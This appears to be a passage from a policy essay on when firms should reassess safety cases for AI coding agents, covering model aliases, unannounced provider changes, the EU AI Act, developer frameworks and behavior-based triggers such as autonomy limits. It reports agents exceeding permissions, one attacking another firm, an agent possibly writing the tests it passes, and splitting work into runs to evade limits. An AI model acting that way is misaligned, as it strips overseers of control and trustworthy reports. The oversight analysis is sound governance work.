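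The new billing model could pass this test comfortably. Its rate of unresolved problems is 75% lower than the old model's, so if the same share goes unnoticed, u also falls by 75%. The margin disappears if its errors are harder to see. If one in ten of the old model's unresolved problems went unnoticed, the new model's share can reach about 18% before the number of unnoticed problems per stretch exceeds the old level. If half go unnoticed, as in the earlier example, that number more than triples, from 0.08 to 0.26.

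Even a new model that passes testing can do more damage than the old one between requests for help. Suppose an agent can update 200 customer records an hour. The most it can spoil in an average stretch without help rises from 212 records to 472, even if it is unlikely to spoil that many. The firm's unchanged permissions protect it as well as before against damage that doesn't depend on the length of the stretch, such as deleting a database, which takes seconds. But where damage builds up gradually, the old model's frequent need for help also limited the harm. Restoring the records afterwards would not recall invoices already sent.

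## What counts as a change, and what existing rules react to

The billing firm could protect itself by reviewing its safety case again whenever it changes the agent. On that view, the upgrade poses no special problem, because replacing the model is a configuration change that somebody decided to make, and the firm could have considered the effects beforehand.

This objection is correct if the firm chose the new model. But a provider can also give an existing model name to a newer version, and the product around the model can change while every name stays the same. The firm's own records may then contain no sign of a change that anyone could react to.

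### The firm selects a new version

Providers identify each version of a model by a short text ID, such as "claude-opus-5". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company doesn't update the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing ID, and it releases every new version under a new ID. A firm that names "claude-opus-5" in its settings therefore keeps that model until somebody enters another ID. Each ID has a retirement schedule, so the firm will eventually have to switch, but its change log will show the date, the old ID and the new one.

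A rule that required a review after every change of model would work here. The renewable certificate that Feng and colleagues propose follows this logic. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that automates the check. The software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from the agent's approved definition, which includes the prompt, the model and the tools. If somebody later swaps the model, adds a tool that can write data or weakens the prompt, the hash no longer matches and the software flags the change.

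A reader can learn little about oversight from the log entry, though, because it would be the same whether the new model halved the developers' involvement or left it unchanged. Part of the effect would come later, as developers handed over bigger tasks, and the log would not record that. Quadri's software does monitor agents while they run, but it looks for things like calls to tools outside the approved set. The upgraded billing agent doesn't need to make such calls, because it does more work with the same tools.

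### The provider moves an alias

An alias is a name that stands for whichever version the provider currently recommends. In Claude Code, for example, a developer can set the model to "opus". Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that aliases "update over time" and lists the Claude Code release in which each one moved. On Anthropic's own interface, "opus" moved to Opus 4.8, then Opus 5, then Opus 5.5. A firm that kept Claude Code up to date and left the setting at "opus" would have used all three models.

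Which model an alias refers to also depends on where the firm buys access. At one point, "opus" meant Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's interface and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that resells the model. Two firms could therefore have identical settings files but agents of very different ability.

Google has a "latest" alias for each variety of its Gemini models and switches it with every new release, after giving two weeks' notice by email. Someone at a firm using the alias may therefore hear about the change, though perhaps only the person whose address is on the account. Anthropic's older aliases, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", move only between dated editions of the same version. In 2025 they typically did so within a week of a new edition, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, which recommended fixed versions for software in regular use.

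Nobody can reliably tell an alias from a fixed version by its name. Google Cloud's *Model versions* listed "gemini-2.0-flash" as an alias for "gemini-2.0-flash-001". At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, because the company changed its naming system between them. Anthropic says that people commonly mistake the newer names for aliases. An auditor who reads a settings file has to know each provider's naming conventions and when they changed.

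When an alias moves to a new model, the firm's change log doesn't record it. The fingerprint in Quadri's system would presumably also stay the same if the approved definition contained only the alias. The firm could look for evidence of the change by comparing its record of software updates with Anthropic's list of releases, and Claude Code can report which model it used when it runs without a person at the keyboard. But someone has to decide to collect this information before the alias moves.

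Naming a fixed version mostly solves the problem, but there are exceptions. Some users who connected directly to Anthropic had "claude-fable-5" saved in their personal settings. When they first ran a certain release of Claude Code, it replaced that fixed version with the alias "fable" and displayed "(auto-updated)" once. It did not change project settings or settings managed by an organization. Lists of approved models can also allow versions they don't name. By default, an administrator who permits "claude-opus-5" also permits Opus 5.5 as soon as Claude Code supports it, and must set a separate option to approve only the named version.

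The firm accepted future upgrades when it chose an alias, but it could not have assessed the later models in its safety case because nobody then knew what they would be able to do.

### The provider changes something under the same name

A fixed model version can still behave differently over time. Anthropic keeps the weights the same but may change the hardware and software that serve the model, including safety classifiers and the logic that turns the model's predictions into text. These changes occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Google makes a weaker promise, that its stable models "usually don't change". Accidents can have larger effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. At first, the company had difficulty distinguishing users'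 complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

With a finished product such as Claude Code, the vendor also writes the standing instructions and chooses the default settings. If the billing firm leaves a field blank in its configuration file, the agent uses the vendor's default, which the vendor can change without editing that file. Such a change alters the scaffold, but the firm didn't make it and the file doesn't record it.

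### Claude Code in early 2026

An unusually well-documented case comes from a dispute between Anthropic and Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. In a post on the programming site GitHub, Laurenzo analyzed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* takes its title from Laurenzo's conclusion. The AMD team had an automatic check for occasions when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for permission it didn't need. The daily number it caught rose from none in early March to about ten. *AMD AI Director's Data*, a secondhand account, adds that the number of files Claude read before editing fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

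Laurenzo alleged that the agent had become less careful, not more capable, so the case differs from the billing firm's problem, but it shows that an agent's behavior can change without any action by its users. Such changes can increase or reduce human involvement. An agent that gives up early or asks for needless permission involves people more often, while one that edits files it hasn't read involves nobody until something breaks.

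The analysis linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display but had probably distorted the analysis, because the saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning. He said two other changes did matter. From February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, the model by default decided how long to think, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium. A commenter who claimed to have written the AMD analysis replied that the decline had continued even with effort at its maximum and the February feature switched off. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic doesn't show users the model's full reasoning.

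In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledged that the complaints had real causes and traced them to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, the default effort was medium instead of high, because at high effort some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once, to save time. Instead it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions.
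- From April 16 to 20, a new standing instruction limited how much Claude wrote between tool calls. In one of the broader tests that Anthropic ran afterwards, it lowered scores by 3%.

Willison (2026), commenting independently, concluded that the fault was in the harness, not the models. That fits Anthropic's finding that requests sent directly to its interface were unaffected. But the three changes can't explain everything in the AMD analysis, which dated a 67% fall in the depth of Claude's thinking to late February, before any of the changes began.

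*AMD AI Director's Data* unfairly calls the lower effort setting a silent change. Anthropic explained it in a dialog box inside the product, though the notice didn't reach everyone. One user told Cherny they learned of the new default only after output quality collapsed and they had lost perhaps a day's work. Most users left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more prominent. Anthropic couldn't have announced the bug, because it didn't know about it.

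A user's settings file would not have recorded any of the three changes. A firm that had explicitly chosen high effort would presumably have kept that setting when the default changed, but no setting could have prevented the bug. Anthropic reports that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and that the bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Meanwhile, customers were complaining and some heavy users had canceled their subscriptions, as Fortune (2026) reported.

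The same mechanism can make an agent more independent. When Anthropic reversed the effort change, it set the default to high for most models and to extra high for Opus 4.7. Badertdinov and Golubev found that higher effort can sharply increase the number of actions an agent takes. If a firm had left the effort field blank, its agent could therefore try for much longer before giving up, though nobody at the firm had changed the setting.

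Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and to gradually introduce any change that might make the agent less intelligent. This self-imposed reassessment is triggered by a change to a setting. But its aim is to protect the quality of the agent's work, which can stay the same while people become less involved.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

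The law might require a firm to reassess its agent. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells it or puts it to use. Article 43 requires it to pass again after a "substantial modification", the Act's main trigger for reassessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Under Article 25, a customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties.

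The billing firm's upgrade would not start this process. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act does not define "agent", and they classify agents by what they do. Coding agents have transparency duties and, if their code goes into products with digital elements, also fall under the separate Cyber Resilience Act. Finance agents are high-risk if they evaluate creditworthiness. Maintaining software that calculates invoices is not, on its face, a high-risk use, so there is no conformity assessment to repeat.

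Suppose the firm had another agent that decided which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in installments. That agent would probably be high-risk, and replacing its model would clearly change the system. Whether this was a substantial modification would depend on what the provider had planned for and whether the agent still complied. Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's level of autonomy, so a new model that left staff with much less insight into its decisions could well affect compliance. The provider could plan for model upgrades in the original assessment, but it would presumably have to explain how oversight would keep working after them.

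The definition doesn't depend on who makes the change, so a moved alias could also be a substantial modification, even if the firm doesn't know it happened. A gradual rise in autonomy is harder to fit into the definition. If staff come to trust the installment agent and stop looking at its reasons, the agent becomes more autonomous without any change to the system.

Nannini and colleagues call a related problem runtime behavioral drift. They describe a compliance challenge specific to agents, which is to distinguish adaptive behavior that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act. On this reading, a provider without good records of its agent's behavior cannot show that the agent complies at all, which is a worse problem than missing a reassessment. This is an interpretation by outside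 experts, who report that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents or on changes in their behavior at runtime.

Other articles of the Act do react to observed use. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems in operation, and to tell the provider and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a risk. Providers or deployers might notice the installment agent's growing independence this way if they counted how often staff stepped in.

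None of these high-risk duties applies yet. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the EU's plan to postpone them was still a proposal. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the plan became law on July 27. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

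### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent system are regulated separately. The model's developer is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider is responsible for the system built on it. A firm that assembles its own agent from a vendor's kit, as the billing firm probably did, can be both the provider and the deployer of that system.

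The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, concerns only the model. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. For each such model, the developer gives the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

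The developer must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, access to additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, serious incidents, and evidence that earlier tests were misleading. The developer must finish the update before releasing a change that requires one. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

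A higher effort setting roughly amounts to more computing power at the time of use. If a developer raised an existing model's default effort and the effect were large enough, the developer might therefore have to update its report, even though the model's ID and weights had stayed the same.

The code also lists a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. Of these rules for model developers, this one comes closest to covering realized autonomy. If one billing firm's agent ran unattended for longer, that would hardly count, but a similar change at thousands of firms might. The developer would have to find out about it, which is difficult when customers run the agents themselves. Even if the developer noticed and updated its report, the code would not require the billing firm to do anything.

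### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI also have internal policies for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. From October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment whenever a model became notably more capable than the last one the company had fully assessed. One sign was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Another was six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning the model and drawing out its abilities.

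Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must discuss how that model changes the analysis in the latest one. Elapsed time and capability therefore trigger these requirements. Anthropic's release of the billing firm's new model might have triggered the second requirement, but the firm's decision to use the model would not have.

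The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release, any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI must also review an existing model again if a significant change in how it deploys the model, such as a major new feature, means that its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. This last condition resembles a rule about settings, but it applies to settings that OpenAI controls.

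The framework sets thresholds for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It lists long-range autonomy only among subjects that need more research. An agent that works on billing software for four hours instead of one is far from any threshold. The framework may soon change. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that the company planned new rules after its agents attacked another firm.

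OpenAI paused access to its long-horizon model in response to behavior it observed in use. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so the people who saw the behavior could also restrict the model.

### Who has to reassess

| Rule | Mainly reacts to | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: substantial modification | Changes to the system or its purpose | Providers of high-risk systems, and others who modify them |
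| AI Act: monitoring duties | Observed use | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice | Capability, tools and computing power, observed use, elapsed time | Model developers that signed it |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Capability, elapsed time | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Capability, OpenAI's deployment settings | OpenAI |

The rules that react to a more capable model apply to the company that makes it. Only the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also apply to a firm that builds or uses an agent, and they don't cover the billing agent. The model's maker may assess the new model thoroughly before release and again every few months, but it cannot know that the billing developers kept up with the agent's work mainly because the old model kept failing. The billing firm knows this or could find out, but none of these rules requires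 it to check.

A careful firm could still read the developer's published assessment when it switches models and check which of its own assumptions the results affect. This works if the firm chose the new model, but if its settings specify only "opus", it may not learn that there is a new assessment to read.

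## The case for triggers based on behavior, and the objections

Since no existing rule obliges the billing firm to look at its agent again, the firm has to choose its own reassessment trigger. It could count touchpoints and the work between them, and reopen the safety case when the figures change. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The safety case relies on a claim about how much work the agent does between touchpoints.
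2. That amount can rise while the recorded settings stay the same.
3. A trigger that depends only on settings will not fire when this happens.
4. Observed behavior reveals the rise soon enough for somebody to act.

The conclusion is that reassessment triggers should depend on behavior.

Engin and Hand (2025) make a similar argument about AI in general in *Towards Adaptive Categories*. They want regulators to track how a system's authority and autonomy move towards set thresholds, because a fixed category can go out of date. In one of their examples, banks classified credit-scoring software as "decision support" and kept that classification even as reviewers increasingly deferred to its scores, until the software was in effect making the decisions.

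*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that a firm has tested and authorized for normal market conditions. A severe disruption can make that authorization unjustified even if the agent's model, tools and login details stay the same. A mechanism that withdraws permission only when somebody edits a policy would leave the authorization in place.

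### Safety cases that rest on containment

Some safety cases don't rely on human attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a human in the loop as important where mistakes do serious harm, but often impractical, and describes sandboxing as another safeguard. If the billing agent worked on a copy of the software with invented customers and could not send invoices, it could not harm a real customer from inside that copy, however long it ran.

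Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make this kind of argument precise. When a user authorizes an agent, the user fixes a ceiling, which is the set of effects that the agent may ever have under that authorization. A monitor outside the agent's control checks every action before it runs. The agent stays within the ceiling if

actual effects ⊆ checked effects ⊆ authority now active ⊆ ceiling,

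where ⊆ means "all fall within". The proof assumes nothing about the agent's skill, so it would survive an upgrade as long as the monitor still worked.

It does not show that the agent does what the user wanted, as Zhang and Zhang acknowledge. A ceiling that lets the billing agent edit the rules for charges also lets it write wrong rules. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, point out that permitted actions can also add up to something forbidden. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. A permission system that judges each request separately would allow all five.

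The argument for triggers based on behavior therefore applies to a firm if its safety case makes any claim that would be false if nobody looked at the work until it was finished. The billing firm's safety case makes one such claim, that developers follow the work closely enough to catch a mistaken approach early. A firm that relies only on containment would learn little from counting touchpoints. It should instead test the containment against each new model, since OpenAI's long-horizon model sometimes exceeded its permissions.

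### What a complete log would catch

The claim that an agent can become more autonomous under unchanged settings is true only if the model doesn't count as a setting. A log that includes the exact model version records the change and can prompt a review, but on the first day the reviewer has no record of how the developers work with the new model and can only predict how much less the developers will see. Zhang and Zhang list a change of model among the events that can make an old authorization stale, and they recommend measuring the agent again. The firm can use the log to decide when to do this, but it still has to take the measurement.

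Some of the increase in autonomy also comes later, as people pay less attention to the agent, and a version log would not record it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, 40.2% of survey respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, and 31.8% reported paying less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. One interviewee worried about permission requests at first but "stopped caring" once they all looked similar.

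People can also use the same agent for more consequential work. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to publishing its changes. The stakes rise even though the model, scaffold and tools stay the same. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 44 incidents in which authority a user gave for one purpose extended to other purposes. In 28 of them, the agent carried the access or authority into later activities.

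The premise that settings stay the same needs correcting. A trigger that depends on a complete log will fire when the model changes, but not when developers gradually stop looking.

### Whether behavior gives warning in time

The premise that behavior reveals the rise in autonomy soon enough is the weakest of the four, because the firm can't observe any behavior until the agent has done some work. Suppose one billing task in 500 causes a serious error, and the firm needs 40 tasks to notice that the number of touchpoints has fallen. The chance of at least one serious error before then is about 8%. If the firm needs 200 tasks, the chance is about 33%.

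Those figures support the argument more than they may appear to. Touchpoints are common, so the firm can notice a fall in their number long before a rare, serious error is likely. But this doesn't help if the agent deletes the customer database on its first day, so the firm can't rely on behavior alone to protect against sudden damage.

Marín and Chaudhary object to purely reactive monitoring for the same reason, and propose using the recent trend to estimate when an agent will leave its safe range. They have not yet tested the method empirically. It would also probably miss a sudden jump after an upgrade, because the trend would be based on the old model's behavior. A simpler remedy is to give the new model a few low-risk tasks first, much as OpenAI got its warning from limited internal use.

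Another objection is that a change in users or tasks can look like a change in the agent. This matters more for finding out what the new model did than for checking whether the firm's safety case still holds. If developers now see the agent's work half as often, the claim that they follow it closely is in doubt, even if the new model didn't cause the change.

A change in who uses the agent can also hide a real loss of oversight. In the earlier calculation, the upgrade reduced touchpoints from 3.77 to 1.69 per four-hour task. Suppose the firm then hires several newcomers who do half the tasks and interrupt four more times per task than the experienced developers. The firm-wide average would be 3.69, close to the original 3.77, even though the experienced developers have far fewer touchpoints than before. The firm would have to compare similar users doing similar tasks to detect the loss.

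A trigger based on behavior also has to ignore minor fluctuations. Engin and Hand, who favor tracking behavior, warn that hypersensitive categories overreact to them. If most alarms lead to nothing, the people who receive them will presumably stop taking them seriously.

People can also manipulate the measure. If managers want short unattended stretches, they can get them most easily by making the agent ask a pointless question every hour. The risk is greater if the agent gets more freedom when its figures are good. Zhang and Zhang note that test results and records of success often come from the same session that would benefit from them. At the billing firm, the agent may have written some of the tests it passes.

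Better measurement also requires more surveillance. To count touchpoints, the firm needs to record only the time, the task and the kind of intervention. To find out whether an approval was careful, it might also have to record how long a developer had the change open, which many employees would reasonably dislike. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) recommends that firms collect evidence in proportion to its purpose, restrict who can see it and limit how long they keep it. A firm could follow this advice by counting touchpoints for all tasks and closely examining only a small sample of approvals.

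Finally, the company that makes the model may not be able to observe the relevant behavior. Anthropic, for example, can't reliably follow whole sessions of agents that its customers build, though the billing firm can do so from its own records.

A single firm's records can also miss some changes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that changes in a shared AI system can affect many firms at once without being visible inside any one of them. It cites a recommendation that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority develop an AI-enabled way to supervise agents, and suggests designing it to detect patterns across firms. It also proposes giving human reviewers live access to logs and test results, instead of having them mainly examine outputs afterwards.

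### Testing the new model before the switch

Capability tests can give a warning before the new model does real work. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions of a system on the same requests and recording whether each version answers, declines, escalates to a person or authorizes an action. Its proposed statistic is the share of requests on which the two versions' outcomes differ.

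Suppose the billing firm has 200 saved tasks. The agent asks for help on 120 of them with the old model, and on 50 of those 120 with the new one. The outcomes differ on 70 tasks, so the statistic is 0.35. Before the switch, the firm knows that the agent will probably ask developers for help much less often, and which 70 tasks to inspect.

The statistic does not show whether the new model was right to continue without help. It also misses changes in an answer's content when the kind of outcome stays the same. For example, if both models finish a task but the new one applies the wrong daily rate, the statistic shows no difference. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the answers for correctness.

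Even a good test can fail to predict what will happen in use. It may overstate the agent's independence, since people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI. It may also miss a problem, as OpenAI's tests missed its model's persistence. A test that uses saved tasks also can't show whether developers will start assigning bigger jobs.

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate based on what they call an autonomy case. The developer would present evidence that an agent acts at or below a certain level of autonomy, and the certifying body would check this with private tests. These tests could make the results more trustworthy, but the certificate would still depend on how the agent behaved in them.

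### What settings are good for

Unlike behavior, settings are precise, and anyone with access can check them. A trigger that depends on settings can also fire before a change takes effect. One can learn a lot about an agent this way without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular kit for making agents, by reading the source code. Seven of the ten fell into the most autonomous class for human involvement, in which agents never consult the user.

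This method is cheap, could cover many agents, and avoids the risk of an agent doing harm during a test. But Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture behavior that emerges only in use, or the way an agent responds to its users. If the billing firm's code stayed the same, its agent would receive the same score before and after the upgrade.

Reading code isn't entirely objective either. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement between the three raters was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the actions an agent could take. Developers often add their own tools, which makes it harder to tell from the code what an agent can do.

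### A hard limit on unattended work

A firm could cap unattended stretches at the length its safety case covers, instead of waiting to see whether they get longer. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes an "autonomy limit", the largest number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human must intervene. The agent may take T actions if there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit the list of permitted actions, the limit and the evidence to a regulator. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, but a billing firm could use the same kind of limit.

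Suppose the firm has assessed stretches of up to two hours of human work, and sets the limit there. Under the constant-hazard model, the old agent would work for two hours without needing help in one of four attempts, and the new one in about seven of ten. The developers would notice the agent stopping at the limit much more often. If they wanted it to continue, somebody would have to raise the limit, and that change would have a date and an author. Growth in autonomy that used to leave no trace in the settings would now require a decision that a settings-based trigger can detect.

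The limit takes a moderate amount of time in this example. If every touchpoint restarts the count, the limit adds an average of 0.95 stops to each four-hour task with the new model. If each stop takes 15 minutes, the firm loses about 14 of the 31 minutes per task that the upgrade had saved.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends treating an agent's autonomy as a budget that depends on money, risk and human attention. On that view, a limit can also be too low, because it keeps an expensive engineer busy with work that an agent could safely do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that too many requests for renewed permission lead to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants. If a firm sets its limit too low, people may therefore grant such broad approval that the limit no longer has any effect.

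Another problem is that a scaffold can't directly measure hours of human work. It would probably count actions instead, and Osogami leaves open which actions should count. A newer model may also need far fewer actions for the same task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the firm would have to recalibrate the limit with each model. Otherwise, unattended stretches could grow under the same limit.

The easiest way around a limit on each run is to split the work into several runs. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system for checking the proofs in statistics papers that does this because long sessions are expensive, not to avoid a limit. A program runs a short session to check at most three results, saves the state and starts another session. If the account reaches its usage limit, the program can wait for the limit to reset and then resume. The system could check 30 results in ten sessions of three with nobody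 present.

A limit must therefore count the work done since a human last intervened, however many runs or agents took part. Osogami proposes counting the combined actions of agents that pass work to one another, but has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses agents that run repeatedly without a user present. The owner grants a standing authorization, with a fixed scope and expiry date, that covers every run. The owner must eventually renew the authorization, but it doesn't limit how much the agent does before then.

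Osogami intends limits to slow the growth of AI autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more permissive and would relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. Zhang and Zhang combine the two ideas. Good performance can earn an agent more authority, but only below a ceiling that the user fixed and that "no performance can move". For the billing firm, good results could automatically raise the limit from one hour to two, but going beyond two would require a new safety assessment.

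### The dispute over mandatory approval

A regulator could go further and require human intervention at particular points. Anthropic argues in its study of agents in use that it is too early to mandate "specific interaction patterns". Experienced users tend to move from approving each action to interrupting when necessary, so Anthropic expects that requiring them to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

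Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules. Its evidence is also limited. It doesn't establish that experienced users catch more errors by working this way, and Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the results. Fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it may need a different kind of oversight.

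Several authors favor mandatory human control. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) would require human review of high-impact actions, with approval from more than one qualified person above certain risk thresholds. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people rise as users give up control. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and prefer systems that retain some human control. Osogami's limit would also require human intervention.

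Supporters of these triggers do not ask for approval of every action, the rule Anthropic criticizes most directly, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Singapore Consensus says such approval becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, but it still calls for human decisions at defined points that depend on risk and reversibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which discusses legal responsibility for agents, also concludes that only critical decisions should need review. The remaining disagreement is over whether to require approval for a small number of serious actions now. Requiring it seems reasonable for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending thousands of invoices, because people can give a few important requests more attention than a constant stream of minor ones.

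Requiring approval doesn't guarantee human judgment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an incident in which an agent had taken over an engineer's place in a process that required a second person. The process still counted that person's approval, although the person was no longer making the decision. The billing firm already requires approval of every merge, but the upgrade can make that approval less informed. An approval requirement would therefore need some check on whether reviewers still understand what they approve.

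### Instead of settings, or as well as them

| Basis of the trigger | Earliest warning | What it can miss | How people can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Before the change takes effect | Growing trust, larger tasks, the size of the effect | Use an alias or leave a field blank |
| Capability tests | Before the new model does real work | How developers respond to it | Choose unrepresentative test tasks |
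| Observed behavior | After a number of real tasks | Early harm, permissions not yet used | Add empty approvals |
| Hard limit | When a run reaches the limit | Faults within the limit | Split the work into several runs |

With the corrections above, the four premises show that a firm whose safety case relies on human attention should monitor behavior, but not that it should stop monitoring settings. The case for stopping would also require the premise that every change worth reviewing shows up in behavior soon enough.

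A firm that uses triggers based on behavior still needs triggers based on settings. Suppose an administrator gives the billing agent a password to the live customer database for one task and forgets to withdraw it. The agent may not use the password again for months, so its touchpoints and unattended stretches look normal. But the firm's exposure rises on the day the agent gets the password, and a trigger based on settings would fire that day. Settings also help explain changes in behavior. If touchpoints fall in the same week that the model version changes, the firm knows where to look first and which version it could restore.

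Proposals for keeping safety cases up to date generally combine several triggers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists model updates, jumps in capability, changes in how a firm uses the system and new information about threats. It also calls for feedback from operations, such as near misses. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) pairs comparisons of old and new versions with performance indicators that have alert thresholds. Nannini and colleagues recommend regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, along with continuous monitoring for drift from the behavior the provider originally assessed. Shajari also counts observed behavior as one of several sources of change.

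This agreement has some value, but it isn't evidence that the combination works. Shajari tested the approach only in simulated trading, and Cuneo and colleagues illustrate theirs with a fictional bank. The main reason to combine triggers is that each one misses changes that another can catch.

More triggers will mean more alarms, but an alarm need not lead to a review of the whole safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and similar machines, recommends connecting each change to the claims and tests it affects. The billing firm would respond to a new password by reviewing what the agent can reach, and to a new model version by running the saved tasks. If the agent did more work between touchpoints, the firm would check whether developers still follow that work closely enough to catch a mistaken approach early.

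## How a behavior-based trigger would work

To check whether its developers still follow the agent's work, the billing firm has to decide what to count, what to compare the count with, how large a change matters, and who responds to such a change and how. It should settle this before the new model arrives, because afterwards developers who enjoy being interrupted less will have a reason to explain the figures away.

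### From a claim to a measurement

Makers of self-driving vehicles have a tool for this, called a safety performance indicator. These indicators are part of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020. Each one is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. If the claim is that a car almost always leaves cyclists at least a meter and a half of room, the indicator could be the number of closer passes per thousand kilometers. The car's average journey time also measures performance, but it could double without making the claim about cyclists any less true.

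A dynamic safety case uses these indicators to keep the argument up to date while the system is in service. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) takes them from UL 4600 and proposes software that helps developers revise the claims a change affects. Its demonstration, which uses a template for a safety case about offensive cyber capabilities, shows how to connect claims with measurements, but not whether the resulting alarms would go off at the right time in a working company.

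The billing firm claims that developers follow the work closely enough to catch a mistaken approach early. Nobody can measure this until the firm defines "early" with a number. In the experiments by Gulati and colleagues, learning a missing goal 70% of the way through a task no longer helped, so the firm might restate its claim to say that in at least 75% of four-hour tasks, a developer looks at the work before it is 70% complete.

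The most direct indicator would be the share of tasks that meet this description, which the firm could calculate from its logs after each task ends. The average number of touchpoints per task is easier to collect, and the constant-hazard model relates it to that share. The average is only a proxy, because not every touchpoint involves looking at the work.

### A baseline for comparable tasks

The firm should record its baseline when it assesses the agent, because the safety case describes how people worked with the agent at that time. With the old model, the average was about 3.8 touchpoints per four-hour task, including the merge approval.

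The baseline should then stay fixed. If touchpoints fall by 3% a month as developers get used to the agent, a monitor that reacts only to month-on-month falls of 10% or more will never go off. After eight months, though, the average will have dropped from 3.8 to 3.0.

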